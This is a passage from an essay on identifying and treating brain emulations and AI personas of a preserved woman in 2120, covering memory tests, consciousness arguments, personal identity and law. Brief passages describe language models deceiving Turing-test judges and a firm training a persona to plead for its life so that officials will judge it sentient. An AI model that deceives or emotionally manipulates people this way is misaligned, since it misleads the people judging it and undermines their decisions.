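Calling a test "necessary" also requires care, because a genuine emulation can fail it. When researchers mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva, manual checks suggested that the reconstruction had missed some connections. Such errors may be rare but still add up. If connections between neurons store memories, an emulation with missing connections would appear to have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Running the tracing software for longer finds more connections, but with diminishing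 returns. How much of her life the emulation remembers would therefore depend partly on how much computing time the firm bought.

So a wrong answer has several possible explanations. Joan may have forgotten the event while she was alive, her brain may have decayed before the fixative reached it, the software may have missed some synapses, or the claimant may have no connection with her brain. The revived woman in case A would fail every question about Peter, but nobody should conclude from this that she is an impostor.

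### Imitators

Right answers are also ambiguous, because an emulation and a persona produce answers differently but the questioner sees only the answers. For any finite list of questions the official draws up, software with suitable records could in principle answer as Joan would have, without any model of her brain. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish case B from case C.

Terasem, a movement founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, invites people to build a "mindfile", a database of their reflections, photographs, videos and documents. Future software called "mindware" is supposed to create a conscious counterpart from these records alone. Rothblatt set out a test in *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment* (2012). Psychologists assess a person from recorded interactions, other psychologists interview and assess software that draws on those recordings, and the experiment compares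 the two assessments.

The experiment has run for years without mindware, its main component. In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025), Ruben Novoa, a vice president of the movement, reports that developers merged its two mindfile websites in 2024, but concedes that "no true MindWare currently exists". Novoa thinks that twenty minutes a day for five years, about 600 hours in all, would produce a strong mindfile. If mindware did arrive and the psychologists found a match, they would have shown that the software was a good likeness, but they still wouldn't know whether it was conscious, because they would have judged it by its conversation.

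Language models already imitate people in general very well. In one version of Alan Turing's imitation game, judges chatted with a human and a machine and had to pick out the human. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Cameron Jones, who ran the study, says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the test "is a game about lying for the models".

Imitating one particular person is harder. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of that author's friends and colleagues. When judges compared the system with a friend impersonating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When they compared it with the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study cannot show whether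 people who knew the author could tell the system from the author.

The game also differed from an official inquiry. Players discussed invented emergencies, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The official in 2120 would want to ask personal questions, but in the version with only human players, anyone who asked one unrelated to the emergency forfeited the prize for that round, because a question about last year's birthday present would have made the game trivial.

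Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an experiment in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely each was to have come from the person they knew. The imitations failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. This is a problem for Joan's great-grandchildren, who will have to rely on strangers' judgments in 2120 because everyone who knew her will be dead.

The questionnaire studies are less favourable to the software. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a model can seem to capture an individual when it mostly captures how people answer in general. Many answers lie close to the average, so a program that always predicts the average will rarely be far off. An earlier team reported that its AI agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Measures of this kind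 can also give a high score to a program that makes the same prediction for everyone, so the result does not on its own show that the agents closely resembled the individuals.

Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and studied what remained, such as one person's unusual fondness for jazz or dislike of coriander. In one dataset, about 2,000 people had answered some questions twice, roughly four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate stable quirks from noise. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of their stable, question-specific quirks, while the language model recovered about 10%. In all four datasets the team examined, always guessing the average scored better than the model.

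Giving the models more information about each person helped a little, but training them on human answers made them worse at capturing these quirks. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that richer profiles brought the content of imitated writing closer to what people write, at least in English, but did not reproduce an individual's style. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that a low average error does not prove that a model has captured any particular person.

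If Joan had filled in a long questionnaire twice before she died, her answers would probably be enough to detect a persona built with the methods in these studies. They might not be enough to detect one built in 2120, because forty years of diaries contain far more information than a survey profile and the software will have had another 94 years to improve.

### Twenty questions about Joan's life

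Suppose that Joan prepared for this in 2031 by writing twenty questions about private memories and leaving them, with the answers, in a sealed envelope with a notary. In 2120 the notary's successor opens the envelope, and the claimant gets 18 of the 20 right.

The score is evidence for an emulation only to the extent that an emulation was more likely than a persona to achieve it. Assume that a true emulation has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, having lost a few memories along the way, and that a persona has a 60% chance, because the diaries allow some good guesses. Assume too that the answers are independent, so that getting one right makes no other more or less likely. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

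(0.9 / 0.6)^18 × (0.1 / 0.4)^2 ≈ 1,478 × 0.0625 ≈ 92.

The result favours the emulation by about 92 to 1. Now suppose that Joan told more of these stories in her emails and voice messages than she realised, so that the persona has an 85% chance on each question. The ratio becomes

(0.9 / 0.85)^18 × (0.1 / 0.15)^2 ≈ 2.80 × 0.444 ≈ 1.2.

The same 18 answers are now almost worthless as evidence. The official cannot tell which calculation applies without knowing what was in the persona's records, and Joan herself may not have remembered everything she had written down.

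The probability that the claimant is an emulation rather than a persona also depends on how common each kind of claimant is, so a ratio of 92 to 1 does not mean that an emulation is 92 times more likely. Personas are much cheaper to make. If 99 out of every 100 claimants like this one are personas, the odds that it is an emulation are 1 to 99 before the test. A ratio of 92 raises them to 92 to 99, a probability of about 48%. A ratio of 1.2 leaves the probability at just over 1%.

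The assumption of independence is doubtful for both kinds of claimant. One damaged patch of brain could remove all memory of a holiday, and one forgotten diary could supply a dozen answers. If the questions came in pairs that were always right or wrong together, 18 out of 20 would be no stronger evidence than 9 out of 10, and the ratio would fall from 92 to below 10.

If a persona were good enough to have a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, a perfect score would favour the persona by about 3 to 1, because a real brain that had been through death and slicing would probably have forgotten something.

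How the technicians made the claimant is therefore better evidence than the claimant's answers. The official needs to know whose brain they scanned, how they turned the scans into a model, and whether they used Joan's diaries at any stage. Technicians who lacked data about her cells would be tempted to adjust the model until it agreed with the diaries. The result would be part emulation and part persona, and correct answers about anything in the diaries would no longer be evidence that the model had copied her brain.

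Records can be false, and a firm that charges for revivals has a motive to falsify its own. An independent body could keep the original scans, rebuild part of the model from them and check whether it behaves like the firm's version. The memory questions would still be useful, because a sound record shows only that the model came from Joan's brain, and the model may not work. A claimant with impeccable records who answers only 3 of 20 questions correctly is probably a badly damaged emulation. If there are no records, the claimant could be almost anything, even with all 20 answers correct.

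### Whether an accurate emulation would feel anything

Even if the records are sound and the emulation matches Joan on every test, people who think only living tissue can be conscious will still say it feels nothing. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers tries to show that this position has a consequence that is hard to accept. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks to someone. Schwitzgebel and Garza's replacement argument assumed that artificial parts would preserve consciousness, and Chalmers gives a reason to think they would. His argument applies to Joan as follows.

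1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of Joan's brain could work exactly as her brain does and yet have no experience.
2. Imagine surgeons turning her living brain into that copy by swapping one neuron at a time for a chip.
3. Because every chip receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaced, Joan's behaviour never changes. Shown a tomato, she says at every stage that it looks bright red.
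4. She is conscious at the start and, by supposition, not at the end. So her experience must either vanish all at once or fade away.
5. If it vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion switches off a whole mind. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe.
6. If it fades, then at some point Joan has only a washed-out experience of the tomato and sincerely insists that it is vivid. She is still conscious and can still reason, yet she is completely wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too.
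7. The supposition is therefore probably false, and the silicon copy is conscious.

Chalmers adds a variation to show that the copy's experience would also be the same as Joan's. Suppose silicon made red things look blue, and surgeons installed a silicon backup of part of her brain beside the original, with a switch between them. Flicking the switch back and forth would make the tomato look red, then blue, then red again to her, but she would notice nothing.

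Chalmers accepts that neither case involves a contradiction, so the argument shows what is plausible but doesn't prove it. It also concerns copies that work exactly as the original did. The emulation in case B is not an exact copy, so the argument applies only if the emulation works like some possible human brain. Finally, the chips in Joan's head are each wired to their neighbours, while in case B a computer calculates what the neurons would do. Chalmers thinks a computer running the right model has the right causal organisation inside it, but several of his critics disagree.

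John Searle discussed brain simulation in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced the Chinese room. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese manipulates Chinese characters by following a rulebook, and people outside the room take him for a native speaker. One reply was that a program could simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by imagining that the man instead operates water pipes, with a valve for each synapse and instructions for which valves to open and close. The pipes reproduce the pattern of neural firing, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that a simulation copies the form of brain activity but not whatever power neurons have to produce a mind.

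Searle also accepts the outcome that Chalmers finds absurd. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagines a patient whose doctors gradually replace his brain with chips. The patient feels himself going blind and wants to shout, but hears his own voice calmly reporting that he can see. Chalmers replies that the patient's panic would need some basis in his brain, and the chips by definition do only what the neurons did. This reply seems right if a new belief requires a change in how the brain works. Searle's story would require the patient to have a thought that changes no signal in his head.

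The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory denies any link between function and experience. It holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts physically affect one another as a unified whole, beyond what they do separately. Consciousness therefore depends on how the hardware is wired, whatever program it runs. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), by Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, applies the theory to a small network of simple units and a basic computer that simulates it perfectly. According to the theory, the computer does not have the experience that the network has, and the paper argues that the same could be true of a computer simulating every neuron in a human brain.

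If they are right, the technicians could give Joan's emulation a better chance of feeling something by running it on a neuromorphic computer, which has physical parts that act as neurons and synapses. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* makes a similar distinction without relying on integrated information theory: a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with a brain, while a duplicate also shares its relevant measurable properties and causal processes. By that distinction, an emulation on an ordinary computer is a simulation, however accurate. But integrated information theory has strange consequences. Scott Aaronson has pointed out that it would make a sufficiently large, regular grid of simple logic gates more conscious than a human being, and Tononi accepted this.

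Anil Seth objects to an earlier step in the thought experiment, the assumption that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Neurons are living cells, and their signalling is closely tied to keeping themselves alive. A part that did everything a neuron does might have to be a living cell too, in which case no chip could replace even the first neuron. Defenders of Chalmers can reply that the chip needs to copy only the activity that matters for the mind, but which activity matters is itself disputed.

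Linssen and Koene describe brain modelling as a series of compromises between accuracy and cost. They say modellers might leave out processes such as cell metabolism and the regulation of local blood flow, whose effects could be very hard to detect in behaviour. If consciousness depends on life in the way Seth suspects, a firm that left out such processes to save money could remove what made Joan conscious, and its emulation of her might still pass every behavioural test.

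Asking the emulation whether it is conscious will not resolve the dispute either, because both Chalmers and Searle would expect an accurate emulation of Joan to say yes. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who trained as a computational neuroscientist, still sees value in asking. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that asking a human emulation whether it felt conscious or was in pain would begin to provide "philosophically relevant information".

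The emulation's testimony would still be better evidence than the persona's. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns of a "gaming problem", in which software that has learned from human writing can reproduce the signs people use to recognise feeling, whether or not it feels anything. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* recounts that when Richard Dawkins suggested in 2026 that a chatbot might be conscious, Gary Marcus objected that he had mistaken outputs for internal states. An emulation that came only from Joan's brain would not have learned to talk about pain by copying other people's sentences. Any complaint of pain would come from a working model of whatever made Joan complain.

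### Acting before anyone knows

The official cannot wait for philosophers to agree, because the firm wants to know this week whether it may switch the emulation off. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes that we assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly. He applies this to animals as well as humans. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail, and researchers should give that mouse virtual painkillers or leave pain out of the model.

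Sandberg applies the same caution to people. He told Live Science that even if we doubt whether emulated people feel or deserve rights, "it is better to assume they do." He also expects early scans to produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after.

The rule is easy to apply, since the official only needs to know what the technicians emulated. In case B they emulated an adult woman's brain, so the emulation gets the treatment due to an adult woman. But the rule doesn't cover the persona, which emulates no brain. It also doesn't distinguish a superb emulation from a crude one, or settle what to do when caution towards the emulation harms somebody else.

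Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can feel, which it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to work out what might harm it. In his view, society then owes it precautions in proportion to the risk. He wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to judge what is proportionate, because the choice involves values on which scientists have no special authority.

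An accurate emulation of Joan would have a strong claim to be a sentience candidate, since several serious theories of consciousness imply that it feels. A panel might require the firm to keep the emulation out of pain and not to delete it while the question remained open. But Birch's framework concerns feeling and was not designed to decide whether something is a moral person, as the emulation claims to be.

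The official can use a simple calculation to decide how sure to be before treating the emulation as a moral person. Let p be the probability that it is one. Let R be the harm from wrongly recognising it, such as money and legal protection spent on something that feels nothing. Let D be the harm from wrongly refusing to recognise it, which could mean killing or tormenting a person.

If the official recognises the emulation, the mistake happens with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)R. If the official denies it, the expected cost is pD. Recognition is the better choice when

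pD > (1 − p)R, or pD + pR > R, or p > R / (R + D).

The threshold is therefore p = R/(R + D). If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. If wrongly denying a person is nine times as bad as wrongly recognising a machine, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the official should recognise the emulation whenever the probability that it is a person is above 10%.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 40% chance that running the right computation is enough for consciousness and, if so, a 70% chance that this model is good enough to count as a human mind. Multiplying them gives 28%, well above the threshold. A colleague who finds Seth persuasive might lower the first figure to 5%, which gives 3.5% and the opposite decision. The formula does not settle the dispute about consciousness, but it shows when the dispute no longer affects the decision. If wrongly denying a person were 99 times as bad as wrongly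 recognising a machine, the threshold would be 1%, and both officials would recognise the emulation.

The probabilities are the weak point. Nobody can count how many past emulations were conscious, so a probability such as 40% only expresses how convincing someone finds an argument. A panel like Birch's can weigh realistic possibilities without agreeing on a probability.

The harms of the two mistakes are also hard to compare. Some philosophers would refuse to weigh a person's life against other people's money. Joan's great-grandchildren might bear much of the harm if officials wrongly recognise the emulation, whereas a person wrongly denied recognition is harmed directly. A firm could also exploit the formula by training a persona to plead for its life, which would raise a sympathetic official's estimate of the probability that it feels without making it any more likely to feel.

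Very large values of D cause a different problem. If wrongly denying a person were a million times as bad as wrongly recognising a machine, a chance of about one in a million would be enough to justify recognition, and it would be hard to exclude any chatbot. Birch avoids this by requiring a realistic possibility, though what counts as realistic is somewhat vague.

The number of claimants matters too. If computation is not enough for consciousness, no emulation on an ordinary computer is conscious, and a society that recognised a million of them would be wrong about them all. The damage could grow faster than the number of emulations, especially if they could vote or outbid living people for housing and medical care. R and the threshold would then be higher for each additional emulation.

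Eric Schwitzgebel calls the underlying problem the "full rights dilemma" in a 2023 paper of that name. Society risks terribly wronging machines that may be persons if it denies them full rights, and risks sacrificing real human interests for things that have none if it grants them. He recommends not creating machines of debatable status. This is reasonable advice for a company designing a new product, but it is harder to apply to Joan, who paid for her preservation because she hoped to come back. Refusing to emulate her would leave her dead even if emulation would have worked.

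The formula also considers only two options, but the official has others. Protecting the emulation from torment would burden the firm very little, so even a small chance that the emulation can feel would justify it. The official could also order a pause of a few months while an independent team examines the scans. If the emulation is a person, it would lose some time with the living, but the official could still correct a mistake, which would be impossible after deletion.

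## Whether the claimant is the person who died

An official can protect the claimant as a moral person without deciding whether it is Joan. Reliable scanning records and good answers about the wedding count as evidence, but what they show depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have argued about since the 1690s.

### Who answers for the past

The modern debate starts with John Locke, who in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* distinguished the "man", meaning the human animal, from the person. A man remains the same man as long as the same living body stays alive, even as its matter gradually changes. Being the same person depends instead on having the same consciousness, which reaches back as far as someone can be aware of past acts as her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* quotes him calling "person" a "Forensick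 Term appropriating Actions and their Merit", meaning a term for settling who is responsible for what. Locke thought that all just reward and punishment depended on personal identity, and that punishing someone for an act he was never conscious of was like punishing a man for what his twin did.

Suppose that in 2030 Joan knocked down a cyclist and drove away, and nobody found out. The revived woman in case A remembers nothing after 2025. For Locke, she is the same human being as the driver but a different person, so it would be unjust to punish her. The emulation in case B has never been in a car, but it remembers the collision, so Locke's test makes it answerable for what Joan did.

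Critics in the eighteenth century noticed that forgetting also makes Locke's test contradict itself. In 2034 Joan remembered her life in 2020, so by the test she was the same person as the Joan of 2020. The revived woman remembers 2020 too, so she is also the same person as the Joan of 2020. It follows that she is the same person as the Joan of 2034. But she remembers nothing of 2034, so the test also implies that she is not the same person as the Joan of 2034.

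### Continuity of mind

The usual repair replaces direct memory with a chain of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* defines someone as psychologically connected with an earlier person if her present mental states exist in large part because of that person's mental states. It defines her as psychologically continuous with the earlier person if a chain of such connections links them, even if the two are not directly connected. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century accept some version of the view that this continuity makes someone the same person.

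Derek Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) adds that the chain must run in one direction through time. The revived woman meets this condition, because in 2035 Joan still had her childhood memories, her temper and her training as an engineer, and the preserved tissue carried them to 2120. The chain therefore runs through her last decade, even though the memories formed in that decade are gone. A woman restored from a scan made in 2025 would fail the condition, because nothing in her mind would have passed through that decade.

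Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit suspects that it matters more than continuity. The revived woman has fewer connections with the Joan who died than Joan had with herself a week before her death. The emulation has more of Joan's memories than the revived woman does, but borrowed cell data has probably altered some of her character.

Whether the emulation is psychologically continuous with the person who died depends on which causes of continuity count. Sydney Shoemaker thinks a person could move from one brain to another if a machine copied all her mental states across, but Peter Unger, who also holds a psychological view of identity, disagrees.

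Parfit's work on memory helps to separate case B from case C. Someone "q-remembers" an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody really had it, and her belief depends on it in the way ordinary memories do. The definition leaves open whose experience it was. The emulation could q-remember Joan's wedding, because the wedding changed her brain and the technicians copied the change. The persona knows about the wedding because Joan wrote about it, just as a great-grandchild who had read the diaries would know about it.

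### Continuity of body

Bernard Williams held that being the same person requires having the same body. Eric Olson supports this in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* by arguing that people appear to be material things, and that a material thing cannot be sent by telegraph. A dog can replace all its matter over the years and remain the same dog, but it cannot do so all at once. On Olson's view, the emulation in case B cannot be Joan, however accurate the scan, because it contains none of her matter. The persona cannot be Joan for the same reason.

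This view supports the revived woman's claim to be Joan, except that her body spent 85 years without life. Locke held that an animal persists through a single continued life, so a strict reader might conclude that Joan's life ended and another began in the same body. It seems more natural to compare her to a stopped watch, which is the same watch when it runs again.

On the bodily view, new brain tissue does not change who Joan is. Even if her whole brain were replaced, she would still be Joan, with a new brain. That is hard to believe. The view is also awkward for customers who preserve only their brains, because its standard version implies that if doctors gave such a brain a new body, the customer would have stayed with the corpse. Some defenders reply that an organism can be reduced to a brain and then regain its other parts.

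A living human body does not guarantee material continuity either. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, describe a proposal to take a preserved body apart molecule by molecule, record where everything was, and rebuild it. The builders could use new atoms, or store the old ones and return each to its place. A body built from new atoms would be a copy made of flesh, and Olson's argument excludes it as firmly as it excludes the emulation. It is much less clear whether the argument excludes a body rebuilt from the old atoms. An official would therefore need to know how the doctors brought a claimant back, even when the claimant has a living human body.

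### Two emulations and one Joan

The technicians in case B could run their files twice. Call Joan J and the two emulations E1 and E2.

1. Suppose that being psychologically continuous with Joan is enough to be Joan. Then E1 = J and E2 = J.
2. If E1 = J and J = E2, then E1 = E2.
3. But E1 and E2 are two. Someone can switch off E1 while E2 carries on talking.
4. So at least one of them is not Joan.
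5. The technicians made both from the same scans in the same way, so nothing could make one of them Joan and not the other. Neither is Joan.
6. A lone emulation is related to Joan exactly as E1 is. If that relation doesn't make E1 Joan, it doesn't make the lone emulation Joan.

Williams made this argument in the 1950s about a man who wakes up with Guy Fawkes's memories. If two men could wake up with those memories, and they could not both be Fawkes, then even if only one man did, he would not be Fawkes.

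Bodily theorists, who deny that any copy is the original person, can accept all six steps. Olson's own objection is that no matter passes from the person to the computer. He does not think that copying is the underlying problem. If surgeons moved a living person's mental activity into a computer piece by piece, it would be much harder to end up with two equal claimants, yet he doubts that anyone thinks gradual uploading is possible and all-at-once uploading is not.

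**One response is to reject step 6 and say that identity depends on whether there is a rival.** Parfit sketches a criterion on which an earlier and a later person are the same if they are psychologically continuous and nobody else alive at either time is also continuous in that way. Robert Nozick's similar "closest continuer" view, from 1981, holds that the later being is Joan if it grew out of her, is close enough to her, and is closer than any competitor. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, notes that Nozick's theory rules out the splitting of persons, though it allows human beings to split.

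On this approach the lone emulation can be Joan, but making another copy can end that. Suppose the firm starts a second copy from the original files in 2125. The first emulation immediately stops being Joan, although nothing inside it has changed. The second copy might even have the better claim, since the first has had five years to change from the Joan of 2035. A firm in a dispute with its emulation could end the emulation's claim to be Joan by starting another copy. Olson points out that if harmless scanning counts as making a rival, Martians could end anyone's existence by copying them from a distance, and nobody would notice.

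David Lewis accepts branching and preserves the logic of identity by counting people differently. On his view, two people shared every moment of Joan's life and then separated, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. This implies that two people signed the preservation contract in 2031, and that there were two because of what a technician did in the 2120s.

Michael Cerullo, a co-author of the biostasis paper, defends what he calls branching identity. He drops the rule that a person can continue in only one successor. On his view, Joan's consciousness would continue in both emulations, and each would be a distinct person from the moment of the split, so deleting either would be killing a person. Making more copies later would not change this answer. But a relation between one woman and two distinct people is not the identity ("=") in step 2. Cerullo has replaced the question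 of identity with one about the continuation of experience, and sceptics doubt that his answer improves on Parfit's.

A different version treats a person as something like a novel. Jonah Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* applies the same distinction between a type and its instances to legal and moral responsibility. Olson objects that abstract objects never change, while people wake up, fall asleep and learn things. If E1 has toothache and E2 does not, it is hard to see what it would mean for the abstract Joan to have toothache.

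**One option is to give up the idea that identity is what matters.** Parfit imagines surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a different body. If only one half had survived, most people would say that the man had survived. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. The man is related to each of the two people just as he would have been to a single survivor, so he has no reason to regard the operation as death. Parfit compares the operation to a drug that doubles a man's years, except that the extra years run at the same time as the others. We can grant that neither of the two people is the original man and still say that he has everything he had reason to want.

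Parfit's companion paper, *On "The importance of self-identity"* (1971), applies this to returning from the dead. It concludes that a certain kind of "resurrection" without the same body should be thought as good as survival. But the divided-brain argument assumes that someone would survive an ordinary brain transplant. A transplant transfers living tissue and case B does not, so a reader can accept the argument and still doubt that a scan preserves what matters.

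Olson tests that doubt with a thought experiment in which kidnappers scan a man without harming him, create a computer person with his mind, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. If uploading preserved what matters, a purely selfish man ought to be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the computer person, though he admits he is not very confident in such reactions. A defender of the emulation can reply that Joan's case is different because no original survives to compete for her concern. But this makes what matters depend on whether somebody else exists, which is the kind of dependence Parfit wanted to avoid.

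| View | A: revived woman | B: one emulation | B with an equal second copy | C: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without rivals | Joan | Joan, if copying is the right sort of cause | Neither is Joan | Not Joan |
| Same body or animal | Joan | Not Joan | Neither is Joan | Not Joan |
| Closest continuer | Joan | Joan, if close enough | Neither, unless one is closer | Almost certainly not close enough |
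| Branching identity | Joan | Joan | Joan continues in both | Not Joan |
| Identity is not what matters | Has most of what matters | May have what matters | Both may have it | Has very little of it |

On these views the revived woman is Joan, or as good as Joan, and the persona is not. So an official can decide cases A and C without choosing among the views, which lead to different decisions only in case B.

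### The comparison with a coma

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a person can survive through emulation, as someone can survive a coma and regain consciousness. They offer this tentatively, as one proposition in a long list, and do not argue for it. But the comparison does show that a long interruption of consciousness cannot by itself defeat Joan's claim, since nobody thinks that a patient who wakes after six months is a new person.

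A patient who wakes from unconsciousness still has the brain she had before, whereas Joan's brain no longer exists when the emulation starts, because the technicians sliced it up. Joan could also be emulated twice, but a hospital could not wake one patient as two people.

Defenders of emulation often reply that bodies replace their matter anyway, so what lasts is the pattern. Olson agrees that bodies replace their matter but insists that the replacement must be gradual, because a material thing must keep itself in existence. On his view, food and medicine can help, but they can't do everything needed to keep it in existence, as the technicians do in case B. People who already think of a person as a pattern will not accept this argument. Still, the coma comparison can't persuade anyone who doesn't already share their view, because it assumes that the patient's brain matters only for the pattern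 it carries. The comparison fits case A much better.

Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, warns that the dispute may change as science advances. Before anyone knew about DNA, it might have been reasonable to say that a child's father was simply the man who accepted the role and whom others treated as the father. Genetics then revealed biological parentage, which many societies came to care about, though not for every purpose. A future science of consciousness might likewise reveal new facts about personal identity, which could give people a persuasive reason to say that an ordinary computer never continues the person whose brain it emulates, even if the emulation is conscious.

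### What people in the field expect

McKenzie and colleagues put the question to people who work in biostasis, the preservation of human beings for possible revival. Between April and June 2025 they invited 46 people, and 22 took part. They asked participants what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", and told them to imagine a full emulation done as well as possible, on brain-like hardware if necessary.

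Of the 22, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards expecting that it would be revival and allow their experience to continue, including 13 (59%) who mostly or fully expected this. Five (23%) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. One was unsure.

These opinions come from only 22 people, so each respondent accounts for about 4.5 percentage points. The researchers recruited through the roadmap authors' networks and a biostasis conference, and several of the paper's authors run or work for preservation organisations. They acknowledge that people who choose this field, and whose income may depend on it, are likely to be optimistic. The researchers asked respondents who would never want biostasis themselves to answer as they imagined a customer would, so a few answers may be guesses about other people.

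The five dissenters are therefore more informative than the majority, because they have every incentive to believe in revival and still think a perfect emulation would probably leave them dead. The same respondents gave emulation a 62% average chance of ever being technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, against 23% for conventional repair of the body's cells. So the method they consider more likely to work is the one whose result is harder to identify with the person who died.

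McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate elsewhere. About 40% called it death and 35% called it survival. Emulation raises the same issue, though the survey question was not about it. The answers show no consensus that an official could rely on.

One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn what it was. So when the emulation in case B insists that it is Joan, it may only be reporting what Joan believed about emulation when she died.

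### What depends on the answer

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human ('Mind Uploading')*, distinguish two questions. The first is one people ask about themselves, whether they will go on existing. The second is one others ask about them, whether this being should have the roles, rights and duties of the earlier person. An official has to answer the second question even if nobody can answer the first.

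Punishment depends on identity more than anything else does. If only the person who did wrong can deserve punishment for it, the official has to know whether the claimant was driving in 2030. On the bodily view, the driver was the revived woman, who can't remember driving, and not the emulation, which can. Locke's memory-based view gives the opposite answer in both cases. Even a bodily theorist might hesitate to punish a woman who can't remember her crime.

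Debts work in much the same way. If Joan died owing an old colleague $20,000, an emulation that is Joan still owes the money, and one that is somebody else owes nothing. Whatever the theory of identity, a claimant cannot fairly demand Joan's savings by saying it is Joan and then deny being Joan to avoid her debts.

Being the same person as the one who died is not enough to establish a right to that person's property. Even Joan herself might have no right to take back a house that her heirs received in good faith. But she meant the money she set aside for her revival to go to whoever woke up with her mind, so the emulation has a moral claim to it even if she was wrong to think that the emulation would be her.

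A promise can bind someone who is not the person who made it. Suppose Joan promised Alice never to tell the family about a baby Alice had given up for adoption. In 2120 the great-grandchildren are curious, and an emulation of Joan knows the story. The emulation ought to keep quiet whether or not it is Joan, because it got the secret from someone who held it in confidence. A solicitor who takes over a dead colleague's files has the same duty. Parfit left room for this when he suggested that people could make "q-promises" and be "q-responsible", ties that depend on psychological continuity and do not presuppose personal identity.

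Marriage is the hardest case. Peter is dead in 2120, but suppose a company had preserved and revived him too. On every view except Locke's, the revived woman is the woman he married, but she does not know who he is. The emulation remembers the wedding and may love him. Deciding which of them is Joan would not give either spouse a reason to live with a stranger.

If the emulation is a moral person, it has basic moral claims whether or not it is Joan. If it is Joan, the firm's position is like that of a hospital with an existing patient. If it is someone new, the firm may owe it more, because the firm has a creator's duties and has given the new person 72 years of memories of another woman's life, including the expectation of a family that may not want them.

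### A new person with old ties

An official could therefore recognise the emulation as a new person who inherits some of Joan's ties. Parfit suggests that people who could divide would call the people they came from "ancestral selves" and the people who came from them "descendant selves". The emulation would be a descendant self of Joan without being Joan. A second copy would be another descendant self, without contradiction.

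The hard part is deciding which ties to pass on. A workable rule is that a tie passes when the reason for it does. The emulation has a duty to keep Alice's secret because it knows the secret. The revival fund goes to the person Joan meant to benefit. A marriage depends on the continuing consent of two people, so it would have to start again. Punishment given because it is deserved stays with the driver, but if the emulation has inherited Joan's recklessness, the official has a reason to keep it away from cars. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related digital minds might share some rights and responsibilities, such as those attached to intellectual property or reputation. Two emulations might then share the credit for a bridge that Joan designed, and neither could sell the design without the other's agreement.

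This option has a serious drawback if the psychological view is right. The emulation would then be Joan, and the official would be telling her that her own life belonged to somebody else. The option also creates a loophole. A rich man awaiting trial could arrange to die and be emulated, and a new person with his memories and plans would go free. The rule about reasons partly closes this loophole, because the emulation would pose the same danger he did and would have a duty to return anything he had stolen and hidden. But the rule can't justify punishing the emulation for what he did.

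For case B these drawbacks seem acceptable. A new person can use Joan's name, keep her confidences and visit her great-grandchildren if they agree, and the official can change the ruling if scientists or philosophers later settle the matter. Treating a new person as Joan could burden it with debts and crimes that were not its own, and could take property from the living. In case A the option would be a mistake, because the revived woman is Joan on nearly every view. Calling her someone new because she has forgotten ten years would ignore the sixty-two she remembers.

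## Reversing a legal death and recovering a former life

The revived woman in case A is Joan on nearly every theory of identity, but the register lists Joan Tarrant as dead. To own anything as Joan or to sue anyone, she has to overturn a record that a doctor and a registrar properly made 85 years earlier.

### Why preservation starts after death

Alcor, one of the main American providers, advises beginning preservation within a minute or two of the heart stopping, because tissue starts to decompose at once. But Mullock and Romanis (2023) explain in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* that the team has to wait for a declaration of death, since starting any sooner could be homicide. Thomas Donaldson, who had an inoperable brain tumour, asked the California courts for a right to be preserved while still alive, but an appeal court refused him in 1992 (Sega, 2006).

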